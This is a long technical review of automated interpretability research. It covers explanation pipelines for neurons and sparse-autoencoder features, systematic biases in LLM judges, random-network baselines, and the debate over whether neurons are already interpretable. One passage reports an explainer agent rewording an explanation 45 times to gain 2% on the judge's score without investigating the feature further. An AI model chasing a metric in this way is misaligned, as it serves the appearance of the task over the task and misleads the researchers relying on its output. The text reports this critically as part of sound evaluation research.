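
Discarding features would leave only the second and third rows. Sorting them keeps every feature in the denominator, so researchers can report an average score and a share of the model for each row, including the features they still can't explain. Sorting also keeps researchers from using a test of what activates a feature to score an explanation of its effect.

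The low-scoring group needs a separate method, and CircuitLens is one candidate. For each feature, it samples 100 activating passages from across the whole range of activations. It calculates how much each earlier token in a passage contributed to the feature's activation through the model's attention heads, and hides the tokens that contributed little. It then groups passages in which the same earlier features and attention heads were responsible for the activation. An explainer describes each group using the remaining tokens, and a final prompt merges the descriptions.

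The tokens that activate the layer 12 feature for things already mentioned have no obvious pattern, but the tokens that contribute through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which refer to something earlier in the text. CircuitLens can also record which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature influenced. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used this to find that the layer 21 feature, which activates on "on" and certain verbs, mainly helps produce "the basis of" and "based on".

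Averaged over the ten Gemma layers, CircuitLens explanations drawn from 24 million tokens had a clarity of 0.43, the same as MaxAct* explanations drawn from about 100 times as much text. Their purity was 0.45, lower than the 0.62 for MaxAct*. With the larger collection, CircuitLens reached 0.62 for clarity and 0.64 for purity. But features that depend on context remained hard to explain. In layer 12, the best clarity for CircuitLens was 0.27, compared with 0.47 for WeightLens on what was probably an easier set of features.

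CircuitLens also takes a lot of computation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues estimate that its input analysis takes eight hours on one A100 graphics processor for every 1,000 features, and that tracing effects on 15 output tokens takes another 12 hours. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 transcoder features each, so the input analysis alone would take about 3,400 hours for the whole model, and the full analysis about 8,500. If WeightLens first explained the 32.7% of features that pass its check, the input analysis of the rest would take about 2,300 hours.

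## Why explanations err in predictable directions

Random errors in explanations are fairly easy to catch, because a second explainer or a new sample of passages will usually give a different result. Systematic errors are harder to catch, because repeating the procedure repeats the error. Automated pipelines make several systematic errors, caused by the evidence the explainer receives, the length of its answer and the way a judge scores it.

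### The strongest activations hide the weaker ones

Explanations written from a feature's strongest activations tend to omit the weaker ones. This would matter little if nearly all of the feature's influence came from its strongest activations.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of it does, using the image classifier ResNet-50. They set one neuron's activation to zero and recorded how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. The average of the two changes is the neuron's impact I(x) on image x. They then ranked the images by activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction β:

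TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Most activating images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block of layers | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
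| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN, an earlier method for describing neurons in image models, uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most. Each has almost nine times the impact of an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the neuron's total impact.

The figures may understate the importance of the top range, because the sum counts every small change in loss, whether an increase or a decrease. They also don't apply directly to learned features in language models. If a feature is exactly zero on 99.9% of tokens, switching it off changes nothing there, so all its effect comes from the remaining 0.1%.

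Explanations fit strong activations best. Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, grouped the activations of learned features in a one-layer language model by strength and found that stronger activations fitted the features' interpretations better. They suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the right one, which would produce weak activations on unrelated text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored explanations on random text fragments alone, without the usual strongly activating ones, and the scores fell significantly. Learned features still scored higher than the baselines, so the bias affected the scores more than the ranking of the methods.

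Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

P(c|x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, taken from human labels or from a model that matches images with text. A regression on images from the whole activation range finds promising concepts. A search then adds these one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would improve the fit too little. One neuron's explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, so an image that certainly shows a sled and none of the other concepts has a predicted activation of 1.97.

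To test these explanations, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked. Their explanations scored more than three times as high as earlier ones. But the method can use only concepts from a list prepared in advance, and ten weighted concepts are harder to understand than a phrase.

### The text collection shapes the apparent concept

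A neuron's most activating passages can come only from the text that researchers search. If that text is all of one kind, the explainer may describe a pattern that exists only there, and testing the explanation on new passages from the same collection won't expose the mistake.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how large this effect can be. BERT is a language model from 2018, and their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of its final vector for a whole sentence, so they are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to MLP neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten that most activated each neuron. Neuron 221 seems to have a clear meaning in each of these three collections:

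| Collection | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | they ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | they describe an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

To find out whether this was typical, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not which of these three types it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

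The result for random directions helps explain the illusion. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one collection may have nothing in common with those in another. A clear pattern among the furthest sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

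Some of the structure carries over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels, 22.7% in the question-answering passages, and 7.4% in both. If the two collections were unrelated, the overlap would be about 6%. But about four-fifths of the overlapping pairs moved in the same direction, compared with the half expected by chance.

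Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several collections of text. For automated explanations, this means writing the explanation from one collection and scoring it on another. The test needs many passages per feature, because a single feature's score already varies widely between random samples of the same text.

### Broad topics replace exact patterns

Explainers often describe a topic or a part of speech when the feature responds to one exact token. The resulting explanation is too broad. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, published examples written by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In each of these cases, the same token was active in all three of the passages they print:

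| Active token | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|
| small | adjectives describing size, or nouns described by their size |
| tasks | nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs |
| Fest | the beginning or end of a proper noun or foreign word |
| lat | common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts |

Spelling patterns are especially hard to spot. Only one of five attempts identified the neuron for the letters "ab". A language model receives whole tokens, without direct access to their letters. Its training also includes far more examples of summarising a text's topic than of identifying where a token occurs in a line.

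Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built the agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, first checked by hand what the standard EleutherAI pipeline gets wrong. They took the first 50 learned features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared each automated explanation with one written by a person. A good explanation had to account for most of the feature's activations, survive edge cases, have clear boundaries, take no more than two short sentences and mention any clear effect on the output. Of the 50 explanations, 19 failed:

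| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input although the feature mainly predicts the next token | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

With a sample of 50, the failure rate of 38% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. One of the factual errors was too vague, describing a feature as responding to "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u". The other was too specific, attributing a feature's activations to the preposition "on" when it responds to nouns about television. One overlong explanation used 89 words to list days and times, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. Explainers can therefore be too literal as well as too vague, and the count of seven doesn't separate explanations that were too broad from those that were too narrow.

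The seven failures on next-token features have a different cause. The standard pipeline doesn't show the explainer which tokens a feature promotes.

Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one word, can catch an explanation that is too broad. If a feature responds to adjectives of size, it should stay active when "large" replaces "small". Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent can run such tests and write its own adversarial negatives. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. They didn't activate the feature, which turned out to respond to recorded evidence.

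### One phrase has to cover several roles

Pipelines usually prompt the explainer model for one short explanation per feature. If the feature has several roles, the explainer can name the most prominent one and miss the others, which lowers recall, or use a phrase loose enough to cover them all, which lowers precision.

Even with more evidence, a single phrase may not describe a neuron accurately. The neuron with the weights for "snowmobile" and "ski" also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations. "Snow sports" leaves out the dogs, while a phrase covering both, such as "outdoor scenes", would fit thousands of images that don't activate the neuron. A weighted list can include both roles, as can methods that write several explanations per feature.

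An explanation sometimes describes a feature's input accurately but omits its several effects on the output. In the Anthropic study, a sparse autoencoder with only 512 features had one that was active on every word beginning with the separate token "P". Larger autoencoders replaced it with many features, each active on "P" in a different context and promoting different continuations. "The token P" correctly explains when the original feature is active and would score almost perfectly on detection, but it doesn't show that the feature merges several roles.

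Researchers can check whether an explanation covers only part of a feature's behavior by scoring it separately on each band of activations or each cluster of passages. If the feature has one role, its explanation should score about equally well across clusters. If the explanation scores 0.95 on one cluster and 0.5 on another, it probably covers only the first.

### The judge resembles the explainer

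The model that scores an explanation is often the same model that wrote it. GPT-4 wrote and scored the explanations in the original OpenAI study, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study and the Llama model in Heap and colleagues'. Oikarinen and Weng warn that an explanation that gets a concept wrong could still score highly if the scoring model makes the same error. Using one model for both tasks favours explanations written the way a language model would write them.

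A comparison with human explanations suggests that the effect is large. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers write explanations of 27 features, using steering and their own test prompts:

| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts trail by a wide margin on the two scores that use a language model judge, but by less than two points on the embedding score, which uses no judge. Embedding scores agree poorly with human ratings, so this is only weak evidence that the judge causes the wider gaps.

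For one feature, the pipeline's explanation was just the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection, while the human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Every passage that fits the first explanation also fits the second, so a judge that applied both correctly would accept every activating passage under the second that it accepted under the first. The longer explanation could lose points only on non-activating passages with "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in ordinary text. The drop of almost 40 points must therefore come mostly from how the judge handled the more detailed wording.

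Such a judge also affects any system that tries to improve its scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once reworded an explanation 45 times, trying to gain 2%, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used its steering tool, because a discovery about the output doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like the pipeline's.

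Judges also fill gaps with general knowledge. The explanation "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% and 99% on the two tests, and the judge had to supply the names of the months. If a feature responded only to some months, the judge would still accept all twelve, and random negatives would seldom reveal the error. Explainers add general knowledge too. One of Heap and colleagues' features is active on the token "Pul", including in "pulverizer", but its explanation mentions the Pulitzer Prize and describes it as a prestigious award for journalism.

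Using different models as explainer and judge removes the most obvious overlap. Oikarinen and Weng did this, although both models were versions of SigLIP, which matches images with text. Models trained on similar data may share tendencies even if different companies built them, so it is worth having people apply a sample of the explanations to the same test passages and comparing their answers with the judge's.

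### High scores from random networks

An explanation can be accurate without revealing anything that the subject model learned. Heap and colleagues tested for this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised layers | random | trained |
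| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Before training | Pythia's original starting values | Pythia's original starting values |
| Control | trained | a new random vector every time a token occurs |

The randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues had the Llama model explain 100 features and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Scoring by detection gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

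In a fully random network, the token "small" still starts from the same vector every time it occurs. Random layers alter this vector but don't erase it, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the token is "small". Text statistics and a fixed vector for each token are enough to produce such a feature, which a language model can easily explain. The explanations stop working in the control, where each token gets a new vector at every occurrence, which suggests that they depend on the fixed vectors.

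Heap and colleagues checked this account by measuring how widely each feature's activations are spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the random versions, entropy was low, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good explanations. Only the trained model produced features that respond to many words with a shared meaning, but the average score did not show this difference.

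The Anthropic team saw something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The autoencoder found many single-token features, such as ones for "span", "file" and "nature", but they could make little sense of the other features. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than token statistics alone.

Other experiments support the same reading. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability but much higher on most tests that use labelled concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports high detection scores for a random GPT-2, but autoencoders trained on it from different random starting points did not learn the same features. The researchers therefore propose checking whether a feature reappears,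 in addition to scoring its explanation.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained subject model but restricted the autoencoder's training. In their most successful version, each output vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each autoencoder and judged the explanations on 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. The average score was 0.88 for the restricted autoencoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

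The output vectors in this version were only partly random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training. Two random vectors in this model's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. Training could also freely change the input vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and detection tests only that. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the input vectors instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

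The experiment shows that a high detection score can't establish that a feature's output vector is right, though random features may still be harder to explain than learned ones.

### What a baseline rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such comparisons as a general rule, testing their interpretability methods on systems that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity because it ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for their number.

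In the proposed test, researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained model beats all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. If three of them match or beat it, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19. Explaining MLP neurons in 20 random networks requires no further training, but explaining learned features would require training 20 new autoencoders.

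The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the token embeddings, and the comparison isolates what the trained layers add.

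Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | What a clear lead over it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations shuffled between features | the explanation contains information about its own feature | whether training produced the feature |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | the layers add something to the embeddings | whether the model uses it |
| Fully random network | training changed what the features respond to | which features owe their scores to training |
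| Autoencoder with restricted training | the restricted part affects the score | whether the features are the right ones |

Shuffling explanations is the easiest of these checks to run, but a random network can pass it. The explanation 'the word "small"' will predict its own feature much better than it predicts a feature for "tasks", even if the network has learned nothing.

Failing to beat a random network doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless either, as Heap and colleagues stress. An invented example shows how equal averages can hide a large difference:

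| | Single-token features | Other features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 90%, scoring 0.95 | 10%, scoring 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Trained network | 40%, scoring 0.95 | 60%, scoring 0.85 | 0.89 |

The random network has the higher average only because almost all its features are the easy kind. The comparison becomes informative when researchers group features by entropy and compare the networks within each group.

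Several incompatible explanations may also fit the evidence equally well, a problem that *Dead Salmons* emphasises and that no baseline removes. For example, "stop" and "stop after don't or won't" can both beat every random network on a test with random negatives. Only examples for which the two explanations give different predictions, such as "bus stop", can decide between them.

Changing a feature and observing the output tests more directly whether the model uses that feature. The Anthropic team point out that the autoencoder has no information about what the later part of the model does with a feature. If changing the feature has an effect that fits its explanation, text statistics alone can't account for the match. The random autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues used as a baseline fails this check, since steering with its directions had no interpretable effect on the output, even in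 late layers.

### Why single-token features gain most

Several of these biases raise scores most for features tied to one token. Parkhamchuk and Payne divided their 27 features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token:

| Share on one token | Features | Standard pipeline | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 89.5% | 70.0% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 87.2% | 70.2% |
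| 10–20% | 5 | 77.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 10% | 5 | 76.2% | 59.5% |

These are averages of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The groups are small, but the pipeline's scores fall steadily as the activations spread over more tokens.

Part of this advantage is deserved, because a feature for one token is easier to explain. Its weak activations often fall on the same token as its strong ones, so an explanation based on the top passages omits less. The explanation may also depend less on the choice of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that promote one particular next token, and reports that their top passages came from at least two different kinds of text. It did not examine weaker activations, so it can't rule out that these neurons have other roles when they activate weakly.

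The rest of the advantage comes from lenient tests. "Adjectives describing size" scores about as high on a fuzzing test as the exact explanation, "small", when the incorrect examples have random words marked. Marking "large" or "tiny" instead would separate the two. Judges can also recognise a familiar word without help, but they are bad at applying the detailed explanations that context-dependent features need.

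How much this inflates a published average depends on how many single-token features the average includes. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million learned features in five models, reports that these features are concentrated in the first layer and become much rarer as residual-stream autoencoders grow. Averages for later layers should therefore be inflated less. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes finding candidates by running each token through the model by itself and recording the features it strongly activates. In that paper's own autoencoders, which handle the current token separately, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token.

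Output-token filters can increase the share of these features, because a filter that uses only the vocabulary projection also keeps early features that respond to a word without promoting it, such as Gemma's layer 8 feature for "primary". Running the same filter on a randomised network with its trained embeddings intact would show how many features pass for this reason.

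## Whether neurons or learned features are easier to explain

Much of the work on automated explanations since 2023 has used learned features because researchers believed that individual neurons were too polysemantic to explain. If superposition mixes several concepts in each neuron, a sparse autoencoder should be able to separate them into features that are easier to describe. In October and November 2026, researchers at the AI interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme disputed most of this.

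### The evidence for learned features

Early studies found neurons hard to explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that reopened the dispute, Cammarata cites two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

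*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several concepts for reasons other than superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). There is no superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and there are as many neurons as concepts, but the first neuron is active on both concepts. An autoencoder could still find the two directions. Learned features might therefore be easier to explain than neurons even if superposition is not why neurons are polysemantic.

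Paulo and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit directly. They ran 10 million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 40 activating passages for each unit. The same model then scored each explanation on 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones. Ten of the activating passages came from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 or 256 most activated neurons on each token. These are the median scores:

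| Units explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 learned features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 learned features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, neurons in the top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, neurons in the top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262,000 learned features (MLP) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, neurons in the top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, neurons in the top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
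| Randomly initialised autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The Llama neurons scored no better than the features of a random autoencoder. Three-quarters of Llama's learned MLP features scored at least 0.64 on detection, while three-quarters of the neurons scored 0.59 or less. The larger number of learned features doesn't account for the gap, because Gemma's smaller autoencoder has only slightly more features than a Gemma layer has neurons (14,336), and its median score is still 0.11 higher than the neurons' on both tests.

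But the neurons were less sparse than the features. In the larger Gemma autoencoder, about 50 of the 131,000 features, or 0.04%, are active on a typical token. The top 32 neurons are 0.2% of a layer, so the average neuron was active about six times as often, and its explanation may have had to cover a wider range of text. To match the autoencoder's sparsity, Paulo and colleagues would have had to count only the top five or six neurons as active. Reducing the number counted from 256 to 32 raised the Gemma medians by only 0.02 to 0.03, so a stricter limit might not have closed the gap.

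Gated neurons pose another difficulty, because their positive and negative activations often respond to different text. Ranking neurons by raw activation would lower coverage by leaving out the negative side, while ranking them by absolute size would lower the score because one explanation would have to cover both sides.

The learned features also had an advantage in coverage. In the larger Gemma autoencoder, 15% of features were never active on the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Nobody can score a feature without passages that activate it, so the median score covers at most 85% of the autoencoder's features.

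Scores for learned features also don't measure what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Even perfect explanations of every feature in the autoencoder would leave the missing part unexplained. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own units.

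The lack of an error term doesn't make neurons the best available units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The neurons did worse on both completeness and interpretability. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and the recent case for neurons rests partly on later changes in architecture.

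### Small circuits made of neurons

If concepts were spread thinly over many neurons, reproducing any one behaviour should require many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and held the others at their average activations.

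If m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit active − m with every neuron at its average) / (m in the intact model − m with every neuron at its average)

Suppose the intact model favours "are" by 4.0, the model with every neuron at its average favours it by 0.5, and the circuit alone favours it by 3.8. Faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but holds the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaves the other neurons active. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

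About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both measures, which made the neuron circuits about as small as those built from learned features. Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because many of them treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the neurons' output vectors have been added together, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the model applies its non-linear function to each activation separately, which encourages computations to align with individual neurons. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neuron and feature circuits.

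This result concerns how many units matter and does not depend on describing them. Arora and colleagues used descriptions in a second experiment, in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked 23 by hand because their existing explanations, written by Choi and colleagues' method, were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group did not. In more than half of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

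The 23 neurons are 9% of those traced, and Arora and colleagues chose them for their clear explanations. The experiment therefore shows that some important neurons have accurate explanations, but not how many do. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that networks are already clean

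Cammarata's broader argument, which the essay presents as a working hypothesis, is that researchers misread the evidence that first persuaded them of superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. It had a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to have nothing in common. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review.

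InceptionV1's last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons when researchers first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, after which 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. This evidence comes from an image classifier, and Cammarata makes a separate case for language models.

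For those neurons, the essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would make the neuron's behaviour less arbitrary, but might not make it much easier to explain. Someone who reads "activates on *iy*" couldn't predict that the neuron also activates on "do it yourself", however natural the connection seems afterwards, so a correct explanation still has to list both.

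In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side.

According to Cammarata, the 90% figure depends heavily on how far down the activation range one looks. One neuron responds to the Titanic at high activations, but also to stories of other voyages and to steam engines at lower ones. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata reports that the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations often come just before the word "boat". The analysis tool did not show this because it covered only earlier text. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% therefore reflects new definitions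 and tools as well as a newer model.

### What the Goodfire measurements leave out

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each of its MLP blocks contains many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers tested whether a few neurons account for most of the computation on each token, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict its activations.

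In the first test, setting the weakest 92.2% of MoE neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

The 92.2% covers only neurons in the chosen experts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) explains that the test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those experts and left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, which implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep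 the rise in loss to 2.9%.

An average loss can also hide large effects on rare tokens. Suppose that removing the weak activations added 5 to the loss on one token in 1,000 and changed nothing else. The model would almost certainly get those tokens wrong, but an average loss of 2.00 would rise by only 0.25%.

For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which parts of the model drove each neuron's activation and which parts used its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations by computational function into "modes". Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in a Llama model. The studies used different models and counted different things. Liu and colleagues grouped the conditions that activate a neuron by meaning, whereas Tigges and colleagues' method can put two passages on unrelated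 topics in one mode if the model uses the neuron the same way in both.

In the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The test left out text that resembles the activating passages but does not activate the neuron. High accuracy on this test also does not guarantee high precision on ordinary text. If a neuron were active in 1% of passages and the judge were right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

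Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the agents' descriptions could stand in for the neuron itself. They switched a neuron off and replaced its activations, token by token, with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in the test, which may be less than all the damage. For example, if switching off a neuron does 100 units of damage and the test can repair at most 80, repairing 73% of those 80 fixes about 58 units and leaves 42.

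The 73% also applies only where the neuron is strongly active. The top and bottom 3% of activations account for most of a neuron's influence, so describing them well could explain most of what the neuron does, though the remainder could still be sizeable. This pattern doesn't hold for every network. In the image classifier that Oikarinen and Weng studied, the top 10% of activations accounted for only 31% of a neuron's impact.

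In a further test, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons. It doesn't show whether a description is complete, because text about just one of the things a neuron responds to is enough to produce a record activation.

### One output from unrelated inputs

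Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, address polysemanticity by looking at how neurons affect the model's output. Their "John" neuron activates on passages about a password-cracking program and passages about the Bible. An explainer that sees only these passages has to work out what connects them, but it can explain the neuron with the single word "John" if it sees the output.

Two unrelated concepts appeared at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A case is one neuron acting at one point in a text, so the result does not mean that 99% of neurons have one concept each. A neuron could promote "John" in one passage and, with the opposite sign, something unrelated in another without adding two concepts at once. The count also depends on what the Jacobian lens can show, and effects that don't appear as recognisable tokens are hard to count.

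The result still weakens the argument for learned features. Paulo and colleagues scored neurons on how well an explanation predicts their activations, and the "John" neuron would probably score badly even though its effect is easy to state. They found the same pattern in some learned features, such as the one that promotes words about reputation, so scores based on activations can underrate both neurons and features.

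Shone and Dunlap also reply to the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they argue that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them one by one.

### Objections to the case for neurons

Random text makes an easy contrast, as the "stop" example showed and as Paulo and colleagues warned about their own tests. This objection lowers the value of Goodfire's 95%, but it doesn't explain why Paulo and colleagues' neurons scored so much lower, since their negatives were random too. The difference must come from other parts of the two experiments:

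| | Paulo and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Explainer | one prompt with 40 passages | agents that run experiments |
| Activations of most interest | every tenth of the range equally | the strongest, of either sign |
| Detection accuracy for neurons | 53–59% (median) | 95% |
| Detection accuracy for learned features | 70–83% (median) | not in the headline results |

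The explainer may account for much of the difference. For learned features, Paulo and colleagues found median detection scores of 0.74 for explanations by a human, 0.75 for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.74 for those by the Llama explainer. But the human and Claude did not run repeated experiments, and nobody has shown that a better explainer would help learned features equally little, or help neurons more.

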